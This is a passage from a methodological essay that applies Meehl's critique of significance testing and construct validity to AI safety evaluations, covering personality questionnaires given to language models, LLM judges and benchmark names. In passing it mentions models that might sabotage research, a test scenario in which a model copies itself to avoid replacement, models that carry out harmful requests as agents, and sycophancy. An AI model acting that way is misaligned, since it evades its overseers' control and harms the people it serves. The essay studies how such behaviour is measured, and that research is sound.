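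In principle, preprints should also help null results become public, since no editor can reject a preprint. The TESS emails suggest that this would solve only part of the problem. The fifteen researchers who thought their results were unpublishable might have posted a preprint, but the nine who had moved on to other projects would still have needed time to write one.

Some null results in AI safety have readers who want them published. Souly and colleagues looked for research sabotage and found none, which was good news for the models' developers and useful for everyone else to know. A researcher who finds no correlation between two safety benchmarks can't count on the same interest.

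## Tests treated as valid once and for all

Even if researchers published every study, readers would still have to work out what the scores measure. Psychologists usually address this in a paragraph near the start of an article. Meehl's tenth factor, the detached validation claim, concerns how they treat the answer afterwards.

Meehl made up "Fisbee's Test" of introversion to show the pattern. In his example, someone writing an article lists the studies that found the test valid and those that didn't, and notes that most were favourable and that the better ones found validity coefficients of 0.40 to 0.50. The writer then says that Fisbee's Test is perhaps the best one available. For the rest of the article, the writer treats anyone with a high score as introverted and never mentions the coefficients again.

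The name comes from the rule of detachment in logic. Someone who has established "if p, then q" and p may assert q from then on without repeating the argument. Correlations don't work like this, because the conclusion depends on how strong the correlation is. Suppose Fisbee's Test correlates at 0.40 with introversion and also at 0.40 with people's need for company. The correlation between introversion and the need for company could then be anything from −0.68 to +1.

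### What a validity of 0.40 leaves out

Meehl considered an introversion test with a validity of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.80, both ordinary values in soft psychology. Validity here is the test's correlation with the trait, or with the best available evidence of it. Squaring the validity shows that the trait accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in scores, which Meehl said a chemist or a geneticist would hardly call respectable. He also squared the reliability, which gave 64 per cent, and concluded that about three quarters of the reliable variation reflects something other than introversion.

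The second squaring is a mistake on the standard definition of reliability. Imagine two equivalent versions of a test. Each score consists of a stable part, which is the same in both versions, and a random error, which is not. The correlation between the versions is the reliability, and it equals the stable part's share of the variation. A reliability of 0.80 therefore already means that 80 per cent of the variation is stable. The scores break down like this:

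- 16 per cent of the variation comes from introversion.
- 64 per cent comes from other things that the test measures consistently.
- 20 per cent is random error.

Four fifths of the reliable variation is therefore invalid, slightly more than Meehl thought.

Random error tends to weaken correlations, and a larger sample makes up for it. The invalid 64 per cent is more dangerous because it may have correlations of its own. Suppose it is all due to gloominess, and gloominess is unrelated to introversion. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, then:

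test score = 0.4 × introversion + 0.8 × gloominess + error

If the need for company has nothing to do with introversion but correlates at 0.30 with gloominess, it will correlate with the test at 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. A researcher with 200 subjects will probably find this significant and report an effect of introversion that doesn't exist. If instead the need for company correlates at 0.50 with introversion and at −0.25 with gloominess, its correlation with the test will be 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, and a correct theory will fail however many people take part. The tenth factor can therefore make a false theory look correct or a correct one look false.

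A validity coefficient can be low because the evidence used to check the test is unreliable. If introversion is judged from friends' ratings, and those ratings have a reliability of only 0.50, the test's correlation with error-free ratings would be 0.40 ÷ √0.50, or about 0.57. Introversion would then account for about 32 per cent of the variation in scores, twice as much as before, but 60 per cent of the reliable variation would still come from something else.

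Meehl expected the complaint that checking everything else a test might be measuring is too much work to require of researchers. He replied only that, until they do it, he doesn't know how much confidence to have in their claims.

### Construct validity

Thirty-five years earlier, Meehl had helped to work out what such checking would involve. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed an idea from a committee of the American Psychological Association. An employer who tests applicants with blocks only needs the test to predict good work, so a correlation with later performance is enough. But no single outcome can serve as the standard for a trait such as proneness to anxiety. To establish construct validity for a test of such a trait, the psychologist has to ask what accounts for the differences in scores.

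In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as academic ambition. The claim is better supported if the test also correlates at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It also helps if the test hardly correlates with social class or career aims, because a measure of ambition probably would.

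Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from what they called its nomological network, the system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observations. People with different networks can therefore disagree about the same evidence. If one psychologist counts only physical assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same study may convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggression and the second that it does.

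They also rejected the yes-or-no use of "valid" that Meehl was still complaining about in 1990. They wrote that the task is to state the degree of validity as definitely as possible. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity test is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36 per cent. The relevant share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent. This range is wide, but it is much more informative than "valid". Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed the advice to quantify construct validity, and that the construct validity of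 many popular measures is unknown.

A researcher may try to validate a test and support a theory with the same data. Cronbach and Meehl thought this was legitimate in principle, because a successful prediction supports every assumption behind it. A failed prediction, however, doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In their example, psychologists expect paranoid patients' responses to inkblots to show signs of homosexuality, because orthodox psychoanalysis attributed paranoia to homosexuality, but they don't find these signs. To find out whether the signs or the theory of paranoia is wrong, the psychologists need separate evidence about one of the two.

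The imagined study of deference has the same problem. If models' questionnaire scores correlate with how often they endorse false claims, the researcher would be counting that correlation twice by using it both to show that the questionnaire measures deference and to confirm the theory. Meehl wrote in 1990 that most experiments contain too few connections to support a test and a theory together, so the researcher needs grounds for trusting the test beforehand.

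### Good figures for a meaningless word

Researchers often offer internal consistency as grounds for treating a test as valid. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises as people's answers to the test's questions correlate more strongly and reaches 1 if the answers agree perfectly. Many psychologists regard 0.80 or more as good.

The psychometrician Andrew Maul showed that a questionnaire can have a high alpha and correlate with another questionnaire even when its items are meaningless. Maul took eight statements about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine made up for a thought experiment about translation. One statement became "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The answers of 400 people had an alpha of 0.91, and their scores correlated at 0.41 with scores on the original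 questionnaire. Maul then tried items made of the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a page, and items with no text except a number, and alpha was 0.96 for both.

Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, repeated the first study with 610 people and asked them whether they had given "gavagai" a meaning. About 81 per cent had, and some of them had taken it to mean intelligence or personality. Among the 77 people who had read it as intelligence, the gavagai scores correlated at 0.94 with the intelligence scores, as expected, since these people had in effect answered the same questions twice. Among those who had given it no meaning, alpha was only 0.55.

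So the gavagai questionnaire did measure something in most people, but not the same thing in each. This explanation is less plausible for complete gibberish. In a second study, 548 people rated how well seven made-up adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, almost as high as the 0.91 for a real list of adjectives about extraversion, and a statistical model with a single underlying trait fitted the gibberish better than the real list. Arias and colleagues found that one group of people mostly chose the middle of the scale, another mostly disagreed, and a third answered more or less at random. People who tick the middle box seven times differ consistently from people who tick "very inaccurate" seven times, and this is enough to produce a high alpha.

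Arias and colleagues conclude that a good fit can have several explanations and isn't sufficient evidence of validity, not that the statistics are useless. Cronbach and Meehl had gone further, warning that high internal consistency may lower validity. For example, the answers to eight near-copies of one question will agree closely, but the questions will cover only a small part of the trait.

### Human questionnaires given to models

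When psychologists cite a questionnaire's validity, the evidence is usually about people. Researchers who give the same questionnaire to language models sometimes cite this evidence too, as if validity belonged to the questionnaire itself. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) studied whether prompts that describe a personality change how models behave. They used a 300-item questionnaire to check that the prompts had changed the intended traits. To support its use, they cited internal consistencies of 0.70 to 0.90 and correlations of about 0.85 with an established set of scales, all from research on people.

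Those figures don't show what a language model's answers mean. In one condition, the prompt described the model as "extremely messy" and "extremely lazy", among other things, and the model then answered a questionnaire item about whether it gets chores done right away. A model can give the expected answer just by understanding the description.

Other researchers have compared models' self-reports with their behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve models questionnaires about personality and self-control, and then tasks such as a gambling card game and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model. About 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, well above the 5 per cent expected by chance. But only 52 per cent of the significant ones had the same direction as in people, about what Meehl's lottery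 would produce. The largest models matched the human direction somewhat more often, one of them 82 per cent of the time. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to the user.

Human personality traits may be the wrong way to describe language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this possibility with a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, with alphas of 0.93 or higher. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits.

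The average correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, meaning caution and a readiness to refuse, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models.

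Noise in the human ratings can't explain all of this. Their reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, and a measure can't be expected to correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, which puts the ceilings at about 0.55 to 0.78, far above 0.09. With only 25 models, though, the estimate for any single trait is very uncertain. The confidence interval for guardedness runs from −0.49 to 0.16. Verbosity is the only trait with a respectable correlation (0.40), and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The study is good evidence that the questionnaire doesn't work well on average, but much weaker evidence about which parts of it might work.

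### Questionnaires that do predict behaviour

Broad personality traits don't predict particular actions very well in people either, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. People's intentions to do something specific predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a standard personality questionnaire with questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game.

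They tested eleven models under about 54 conditions each, varying the system prompt and the randomness of the answers. The table gives the average correlation between a model's answers to the specific questions and its behaviour, both when the two were tested in the same conversation and when they were tested in separate ones.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (how the model reports its confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
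| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the first three tasks, the personality questionnaire's correlations were no higher than about 0.07, so the choice of instrument clearly matters. The context also matters, since the correlation for sycophancy vanished when the model could no longer see its questionnaire answers. Apparently, answering the questions had influenced what it did next. Only two of the eleven models still had a clearly positive overall correlation when the questionnaire and the tasks were in separate conversations. A developer who wants to predict how a model will treat users can't rely on a correlation that exists only when the model has just filled in a questionnaire.

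On implicit bias, models made more stereotyped associations when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreeing with their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. But the opposite result would also have had precedents in people, so this was a weak test of the theory. The questions still predict the behaviour, but in the opposite direction from what their wording suggests.

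These correlations describe changes within each model from one condition to another. They can't show whether the questions would correctly rank different models, which is what the study of deference requires and what Contreras tested. Citing the 0.53 for honesty to justify ranking models by questionnaire would use evidence of validity for one kind of comparison to support another.

### From answers to actions

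Most safety questionnaires describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right, rather than asking about personality. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such tests lack construct validity when people use them to judge how models will behave as agents. In one of their examples, the model is a babysitter and can either keep the child safe or expose it to something potentially lethal, and picking the right option shows only that the model can recognise it.

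To get from such answers to a claim about safety, they argue, one has to assume that the answers generalise to the model's behaviour with a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and act as an agent. One also has to assume that the behaviour generalises across real situations. They concentrate on the scaffold, which changes four things:

- Inputs: a questionnaire might tell the model plainly that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it will copy itself. An agent might have to infer the replacement from an email among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy.
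- Outputs: a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options, while an agent has to build a plan out of many small actions that may look harmless individually.
- Interaction: an agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them.
- Internal processing: scaffolds add memory and prompts for planning, which change how the model reaches a decision.

Their evidence includes experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests when acting as agents, which is directly relevant to safety. Other evidence is less relevant, such as a scaffold that raised success at an arithmetic game from about 7 to as much as 74 per cent. This shows that agents can do more, but not that a questionnaire would rank models wrongly. If scaffolds made every model more dangerous by the same amount, the safest model on the questionnaire would still be the safest agent.

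Nobody has yet measured the questionnaires' validity coefficient, which is the correlation, across many models, between questionnaire scores and harmful actions by agents built on those models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their reasons are preliminary and that whether answers generalise to agents is an open empirical question. They think that, until somebody measures this correlation, the burden of proof falls on people who use the questionnaires as safety tests, which seems fair.

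### Judges that agreed with people somewhere else

Researchers who use an LLM judge often cite earlier work in which a judge agreed well with people. But agreement depends on what is being rated. Contreras had three leading models rate the same kinds of replies as the human raters, using the same statements. The human and LLM ratings correlated at 0.51 on average across the five traits. The correlation was 0.63 for guardedness but only 0.25 for deference, with an interval for deference that included zero. A researcher who cited the average to justify using these judges to study deference would be using them on the trait with the weakest evidence of validity.

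The judges also seem to have understood verbosity differently from the human raters. Their ratings of it correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with 0.44 for the humans' ratings. A long answer to a complicated question may not seem verbose to a person.

When an LLM judge disagrees with people, the judge isn't necessarily wrong. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of thermometers, which people first trusted because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Thermometers turned out to be more consistent than touch and to fit better into physical theory, so nobody now corrects them by touch. LLM judges might likewise become better than the human ratings that first justified them, particularly where those ratings have a reliability of 0.31. To show this, researchers would need to find that the judges' ratings predict other things better than human ratings do, such as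 which replies users complain about, because high agreement among judges wouldn't be enough.

Agreement between an LLM judge and a model's description of itself would not be enough to validate a questionnaire. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings, but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was only just significant, and it was one of several possible comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a researcher who validated a questionnaire against LLM judges could get an encouraging result that human raters wouldn't support.

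The most detailed study of how much scores depend on the judge comes from psychiatry. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, combined eleven open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each rated 189 interviews, and Lin compared the ratings with the participants' own answers to a standard symptom questionnaire. The choice of model accounted for 30.0 per cent of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5 per cent.

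By a common standard, 540 of the raters were accurate, because a random participant above the questionnaire's threshold for depression had at least a 70 per cent chance of getting a higher score from them than a random participant below it. Yet two of these raters disagreed, on average, on the screening results of 40 per cent of participants. Typical versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked participants about equally well. But in a group of 100 people, with about 30 above the threshold, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

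Most of this disagreement came from raters being too strict or too lenient, and small details could change how strict or lenient they were. Some versions labelled the answers A to D. Reversing the order, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

The median alpha was 0.91, but alpha was almost uncorrelated with accuracy across the 880 raters (r = 0.02). Lin suggests that a model can score all the symptoms consistently from one overall impression, whether or not that impression is right. The consistency of a rater's scores when the instructions were reworded was a much better indicator of accuracy (r = 0.71).

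Researchers can correct a rater with local data. Lin used 40 participants with known questionnaire results to reset each rater's threshold, which raised accuracy on the remaining participants from 61 to 75 per cent and halved the disagreement. But some corrections didn't transfer to other interviews. When Lin subtracted each rater's average error in the first set from its scores in a second set of 86 interviews, the share flagged fell from 51 to 23 per cent, although 34 per cent of those participants were above the threshold. Researchers therefore need to check again that a correction is valid when the material changes.

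The larger models in Lin's study ranked people better but were no better at judging how many to flag, so more capable models alone may not solve the problem. The study compared the models' judgments with participants' questionnaire answers, which aren't a diagnosis, so some of the apparent error may come from the questionnaire.

In the study of deference, if the judge too readily counts replies that open with "Good point" as endorsements, it will inflate the measured endorsement rates of warm models. Those models probably also score high on the agreeableness questionnaire, so the judge's error would create the predicted correlation.

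### Names on benchmarks

A benchmark's name can imply that it is a valid measure, even without any figures. A high score on the deference scale in Contreras's questionnaire means that a model stays within the scope of a request and withholds its own judgment. Such a model might still refuse to agree with a false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so the scale may not suit every study of deference, despite its name and its alpha of 0.974.

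ETHICS, a set of multiple-choice questions about morality, is another example. Fitz and colleagues found that scores on it could fall significantly when a prompt told a model to be careless, lazy and disorganised. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell in some models but changed little in others. A model that follows such a prompt may answer moral questions carelessly without having worse values, so anyone who uses the score to measure ethics has to rule this out.

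Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a statistical method for separating benchmark scores from the abilities behind them. Psychologists usually look for a few hidden factors that explain why scores correlate, but with language models the largest factor tends to be little more than model size. Computer scientists instead predict scores from size, or from a summary of other scores, but ignore measurement error. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two approaches by assuming that a language model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn produce the benchmark scores, with some error.

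Kearns fitted it to results from a large public leaderboard. It explained the scores more simply than the psychologists' method and no longer produced a dominant factor that reflected model size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

The predictions are the more important result, since the gavagai studies show that even nonsense can fit a statistical model well. But they are predictions of other benchmark scores, and Kearns argues that people care whether a model can do mathematics, for example to file their taxes, not how it scores on a mathematics benchmark. Kearns also hopes that combining many benchmarks will average out their individual faults, but this won't remove faults they share, such as a common answer format. The method deals with capabilities, for which size is a strong predictor. Nobody has found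 an equally strong predictor for a disposition such as deference, so the first link in Kearns's chain would be much weaker there.

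## What the factors do to a tally of results when they act together

A reviewer who counts successes and failures sees only the combined effect of all ten factors. Meehl worked through an example of the counts two theories might get, one entirely true and the other worthless.

### A true theory and a worthless one

In the true theory's field, the real correlation between the two measures is 0.50. With 37 people in each group, a study has a power of 0.96. But the prediction also depends on two auxiliary theories with a probability of 0.85 each, a ceteris paribus clause with a probability of 0.80, and a 0.90 chance that the researcher set up the conditions as described. Meehl multiplied the power by these probabilities and got 0.59, so of 100 studies, 59 support the theory and 41 don't.

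All 59 successes are published. Authors submit just over half of the 41 failures, and editors accept just over half of those, so about a quarter of the failures (11) are published. A reviewer finds 59 successes among 70 published studies, a box score of 84 per cent.

Only the crud factor helps the worthless theory. Variables in its field typically correlate at 0.25 or 0.30, but researchers drop the pairs that look weak in pilot studies, and those they keep correlate at about 0.40, which gives a power of 0.86. The theory's predicted direction is right half the time, so 43 of 100 studies support it. Of the 57 failures, 15 are published, so 43 of the 58 published studies, or 74 per cent, support the theory.

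Meehl called these assumptions perhaps somewhat pessimistic but not far-fetched. If they are right, a theory with no truth in it scores only ten percentage points lower in a review than a completely true one.

### Checking the sums

The figure of 0.59 is 0.96 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90. Meehl counted the 0.85 only once, although his example has two auxiliary theories. Counting it twice gives 0.50. Of the 50 failures, 13 are then published, and the true theory's box score falls to 79 per cent. The corrected gap is only five points, so the example is more damaging than Meehl's error made it look.

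Another simplification has the opposite effect. Meehl applied the crud factor only to the worthless theory. But if a true theory's auxiliary theory is false, the two measures will still correlate for other reasons, and the prediction may succeed by luck. The probability that all the premises hold is about 0.52. Suppose the study succeeds 43 per cent of the time in the remaining cases, as it does for the worthless theory. The chance of success is then 0.52 × 0.96 + 0.48 × 0.43, or about 0.71, and the box score is 90 per cent. This is probably too generous, because when the ceteris paribus clause is false, something is working against the predicted effect, so lucky successes should be less common. With Meehl's other numbers, a reasonable score for the true theory is between 79 and 90 per cent.

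Anyone can try other values with a simple formula:

box score = s ÷ [s + f(1 − s)]

Here *s* is the chance that a study succeeds, and *f* is the share of failures that are published, assuming every success is published. Only the first row of the table is Meehl's.

| Assumptions | True theory: chance of success | True theory: box score | Worthless theory: chance of success | Worthless theory: box score |
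|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meehl's | 0.59 | 84% | 0.43 | 74% |
| Both auxiliary theories counted | 0.50 | 79% | 0.43 | 74% |
| Crud also helps the true theory | 0.71 | 90% | 0.43 | 74% |
| As above, and common sense always picks the right direction | 0.91 | 98% | 0.86 | 96% |
| Crud helps both, and only one failure in 24 gets into print | 0.71 | 98% | 0.43 | 95% |

The last two rows are closest to what psychology journals publish, since about 96 per cent of ordinary articles support their first hypothesis. Haeffel attributes this record to bias, citing failed replications and questionable research practices. Under the assumptions in those two rows, a reviewer would see almost no difference between a true theory and a worthless one.

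A worthless theory in one field can outscore a true one in another. Meehl blamed this partly on money. A well-known researcher with a large grant can send questionnaires to thousands of people, while a graduate student may have to test each person individually. Suppose the student's theory is true, but the study has only 60 per cent power and the field has so little crud that a broken derivation almost never succeeds by luck. With the same four premises, the student's theory scores about 64 per cent. The well-known researcher's theory is worthless, but it scores 79 per cent with samples so large that every prediction in the right direction is significant.

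### Why more studies may not help

Meehl described the factors' effects as sizeable, opposed, variable and unknown. The two scores are so close together because the effects are opposed. Either group of factors alone would leave a gap that was easy to see. If only the first five factors existed, and journals published everything, the true theory in the corrected example would succeed in 50 per cent of studies and the worthless one in 5 per cent. If the premises were certain and only crud, pilot studies and selective publication remained, the scores would be 99 and 74 per cent.

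A reader with enough studies can still tell close scores apart. If true theories in a field were known to score 84 per cent and worthless ones 74, a reader would need about 175 published studies to tell which kind a theory was, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. For scores of 79 and 74 per cent, the reader would need about 780. Those are large literatures, but 196 papers on the risky shift had appeared by the end of the 1960s.

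Readers don't know what scores to expect. Suppose a theory succeeds in 84 of 100 published studies. If worthless theories in the field are known to score 74 per cent, this result is about 18 times as likely for a true theory as for a worthless one (a likelihood ratio of 18). But suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that common sense picks the right direction two times in three, in which case a worthless theory would also score 84 per cent. The likelihood ratio then drops to 1.9. It can never exceed 2, even if thousands more studies succeed at the same rate, because they would confirm the 84 per cent without showing what produced it.

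So the argument depends mostly on the factors' effects being unknown. Because the effects vary between fields, they remain unknown in one field even when someone has measured them in another. They also have to be sizeable, or not knowing them would do no harm.

### What a reader should believe

Meehl also used a likelihood ratio of 2 in a short calculation about how much confidence a theory deserves. He thought it fair to say that all half a dozen major theories of animal learning from his youth had since been refuted. He couldn't believe that theories of personality or social behaviour started with better prospects, and he put the chance that such a theory was true, or close enough to the truth to survive a generation of research, at one in ten at most.

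With a prior probability of one in ten and a likelihood ratio of 2, Meehl got a posterior probability of 0.20, or odds of four to one against. He seems to have doubled the probability, but Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

prior odds of 1 to 9 × 2 = posterior odds of 2 to 9

That is a probability of 2/11, or about 0.18. The error is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the prior, since someone who starts at even odds ends at 0.67 with the same evidence.

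Szucs and Ioannidis explain why such priors are hard to judge. They imagine a researcher who knows of one published study that found an effect and has heard at conferences about nine failed replications with high statistical power. That researcher might reasonably give the effect a probability of one in ten. Someone who reads only the journals would know only about the published study.

Meehl wrote that a record of seven successes to three failures, or six to four, is close to worthless as evidence of a theory's verisimilitude. With his scores of 84 per cent for true theories and 74 per cent for worthless ones, the same method gives a seven-to-three record as 0.57 times as likely for a true theory as for a worthless one, so the record counts slightly against the theory. If true theories scored 79 per cent and worthless ones 57, the same record would count very slightly in the theory's favour.

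### Judgement instead of counting

Psychologists could reply that good reviewers weigh the quality of each study and form a reasoned judgement about the whole, rather than simply counting results. Meehl agreed that reviewing requires judgement and said he didn't want to replace it with a formula. But he asked how well reasoned the judgement could be when the reviewer can't put a number on any of the factors. A reviewer may leave out studies with low power or doubtful auxiliary theories, but the remaining box score will then depend heavily on the reviewer's guesses about which ones are doubtful. Two careful reviewers could exclude different studies and reach opposite conclusions.

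Serlin and Lapsley had already defended counting confirmations in 1985, in reply to Meehl's earlier papers. Meehl had written that a theory with seven facts for it and three against it is in bad shape. They answered that, on Lakatos's account of science, no result refutes a theory until a better theory is available, and that successful theories in physics have survived "oceans of anomalies". They concluded that it can be rational to count confirmations, and to look for a false ceteris paribus clause when a study fails.

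This is a fair description of physics, and Meehl accepted much of it in his writing on when to defend a theory. But Lakatos gave a theory credit for predicting *new* facts. Seven correct predictions are weak evidence for a theory when a worthless one would probably have got them right too.

Serlin and Lapsley also complained that the lottery of theories describes an imaginary case, because psychologists deduce the direction of an effect from the theory and never pick it at random. That is true, but the box score is still a poor test of a theory, because a worthless theory predicts the right direction more often when common sense guides the choice than when the choice is random.

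### Why it works for fertiliser

Students often told Meehl that something must be wrong with his argument, because significance tests had worked so well in agronomy, where Ronald Fisher developed many of them. Meehl knew a biometrician who doubted that the tests had worked well even there, but Meehl was willing to assume they had.

Agronomists have the advantage of being able to assign treatments to plots at random. They also know roughly which quantities are sensible, since nobody would spread potassium nitrate at a pound per square yard or expect any affordable fertiliser to multiply the wheat harvest by five. If one fertiliser costs 20 per cent more than another and raises the yield by 2 per cent, nobody will care whether the difference is statistically significant. They can therefore work out how large an effect they need to detect, and so how many plots to use.

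Meehl's main point was that the statistical hypothesis is much closer to the theory in agriculture than in soft psychology. Suppose an experiment refutes the hypothesis that potash has no effect on corn or harms it. The only remaining possibility is that potash helps corn grow, which is all the "theory" claimed. Someone could object that this doesn't strictly prove that the potash was responsible, but would have no sensible alternative to suggest. For most findings in soft psychology, Meehl thought, a few graduate students could come up with a dozen plausible alternatives in a morning. A fertiliser may also quite possibly have no effect at all, in which case the test gives a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, as it is designed to.

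Meehl thought that the distance between hypothesis and theory, together with the crud factor, made psychology's method radically defective and probably beyond repair, even if researchers could remove the other factors. This argument is separate from the one about box scores, which depends on not knowing the size of the factors. It would still apply to a field with honest journals, large samples and careful assistants, because a theory would have just as many alternatives.

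### Defences of significance tests

Chow (1998), in *The null-hypothesis significance-test procedure is still warranted*, defended significance tests within an account of theory testing in the spirit of Popper, using both deductive and inductive rules. *Losing Sight of the Sign*, a post on the blog Replication Index, gives a more specific defence concerning the direction of an effect, and traces part of the confusion about these tests to Fisher's field trials of the 1920s. Fisher's F-test checks whether several treatments differ, and it squares the differences, so the result doesn't show which treatment did better. Psychologists then used it for experiments with only two groups, and got used to asking whether there was an effect instead of which way it went.

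With two groups, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level amounts to two one-sided tests at 2.5 per cent each. A significant result therefore supports a conclusion about which group scores higher, which researchers often don't know in advance, as well as rejecting a difference of exactly zero, which everyone knew to be false. This is a good reply to people who say that significance tests never teach anyone anything. It doesn't answer Meehl, because his calculations already used one-sided tests, and the worthless theory in his example gets its 43 successes by predicting the direction correctly.

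Lykken suggested in 1968 that a theory should make several predictions at once. This helps if the predicted directions are hard to guess. A worthless theory that succeeds 43 per cent of the time would pass five independent tests only about 1.5 per cent of the time. But if common sense always picks the right direction, the theory would pass all five 47 per cent of the time. Also, five questionnaires given to the same people aren't independent tests.

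Szucs and Ioannidis accept that significance tests may be legitimate when a theory makes a precise numerical prediction, but they want psychologists to stop using them as the default. Meehl held a similar view, since he never objected to how physicists use significance tests.

### Averaging the effects

Reviewers now often use meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes from many studies, instead of counting significant results. Counting is a poor way to combine studies. As *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* points out, even if an effect is real and every study has 80 per cent power, only one of two studies will be significant about a third of the time. A tally makes this look like a conflict, although the two estimates may be almost the same.

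In an addendum, Meehl called meta-analysis arguably the most important methodological contribution of that generation of psychologists, and suggested that his own paper helped the case against box scores. But its inventors meant it for questions such as whether psychotherapy works or smaller classes help pupils, where a larger effect is better. For a theory, an effect can be too large as well as too small. A meta-analysis may show precisely that a correlation is 0.30 without showing whether the theory's prediction of it was risky. Meehl thought the method could still help reviewers find the auxiliary theories responsible for a good theory's failures.

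Half of the predictions made from the worthless theory in Meehl's example have the wrong sign, so the average effect, measured in the predicted direction, is zero. A meta-analysis of all 100 studies would show this, but a box score doesn't, because it gives a strong result in the wrong direction the same weight as a near miss.

But if only a quarter of the failures are published, the average effect in the published studies is about 0.39 standard deviations in the predicted direction. The meta-analyst would report a sizeable, highly significant effect in support of a theory with no truth in it. A companion post to *Losing Sight of the Sign* also warns that meta-analysis of small studies gives precise estimates only when researchers report their results without selection. It calls selection bias the biggest threat to the credibility of significance tests in practice.

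### Correcting for selection

Selection can still be analysed, however. Wilson and Wixted (2023), in *On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes*, reconsidered the Open Science Collaboration's well-known attempt to repeat 100 psychology experiments, published in 2015. Of the 97 original experiments that had reported significant results, only 36 per cent gave significant results when repeated. Many people concluded that nearly two thirds of the original findings were false.

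Wilson and Wixted argue that nobody can interpret the 36 per cent without a model of what happened before publication. In theirs, half the effects that psychologists test are real, the real ones are half a standard deviation in size, studies have 50 per cent power, and journals publish only significant results. Then 91 per cent of published findings are true positives:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.91

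Only 58 per cent of the original results should be significant when repeated, because the original studies overstate the effects and people who plan a replication around the published size will use too few subjects. If the effects also shrink a little because nobody can copy an experiment exactly, the expected figure drops to 45 per cent. The remaining failures to replicate could be due to questionable practices in the original studies, faults in the replications, or both.

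The model shows that a fairly healthy literature can produce an alarming replication rate, but this result depends on the assumption that half the tested effects are real. If only one in ten were real and nothing else changed, about 53 per cent of the published findings would be true positives and roughly 36 per cent would replicate, which matches the observed rate. This alternative fits the effect sizes less well, because it predicts a smaller average than the replications found. Replication data can therefore narrow down the possibilities, which a box score can't do, but they don't determine which one is correct.

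A true positive in this model is a true statistical hypothesis, meaning that the effect exists and has the right sign. Every correlation that Meehl found among the Minnesota students would count as one, including the link between being Baptist and enjoying dancing. Crud correlations like these replicate very well, so a literature could consist entirely of true positives and still support the wrong theories.

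Wilson and Wixted also think that publication bias does more good than harm, because publishing every null result would make the useful ones hard to find among the uninformative ones. That may be a sensible way to run a journal, but a reviewer then has to estimate the number of failures instead of counting them.

### How much the argument proves

A literature can still be informative when its biases are unknown. The ten factors may be small in some fields, and a reader who can't measure them may still be able to limit how large they could be. Suppose a field publishes every result, and nobody could guess the directions of its effects in advance. A worthless theory should then succeed no more than half the time, however large the samples. If a theory succeeded in 45 of 50 studies, a reader could be almost certain that its predictions weren't random, although a rival theory that made the same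 predictions would deserve the same credit.

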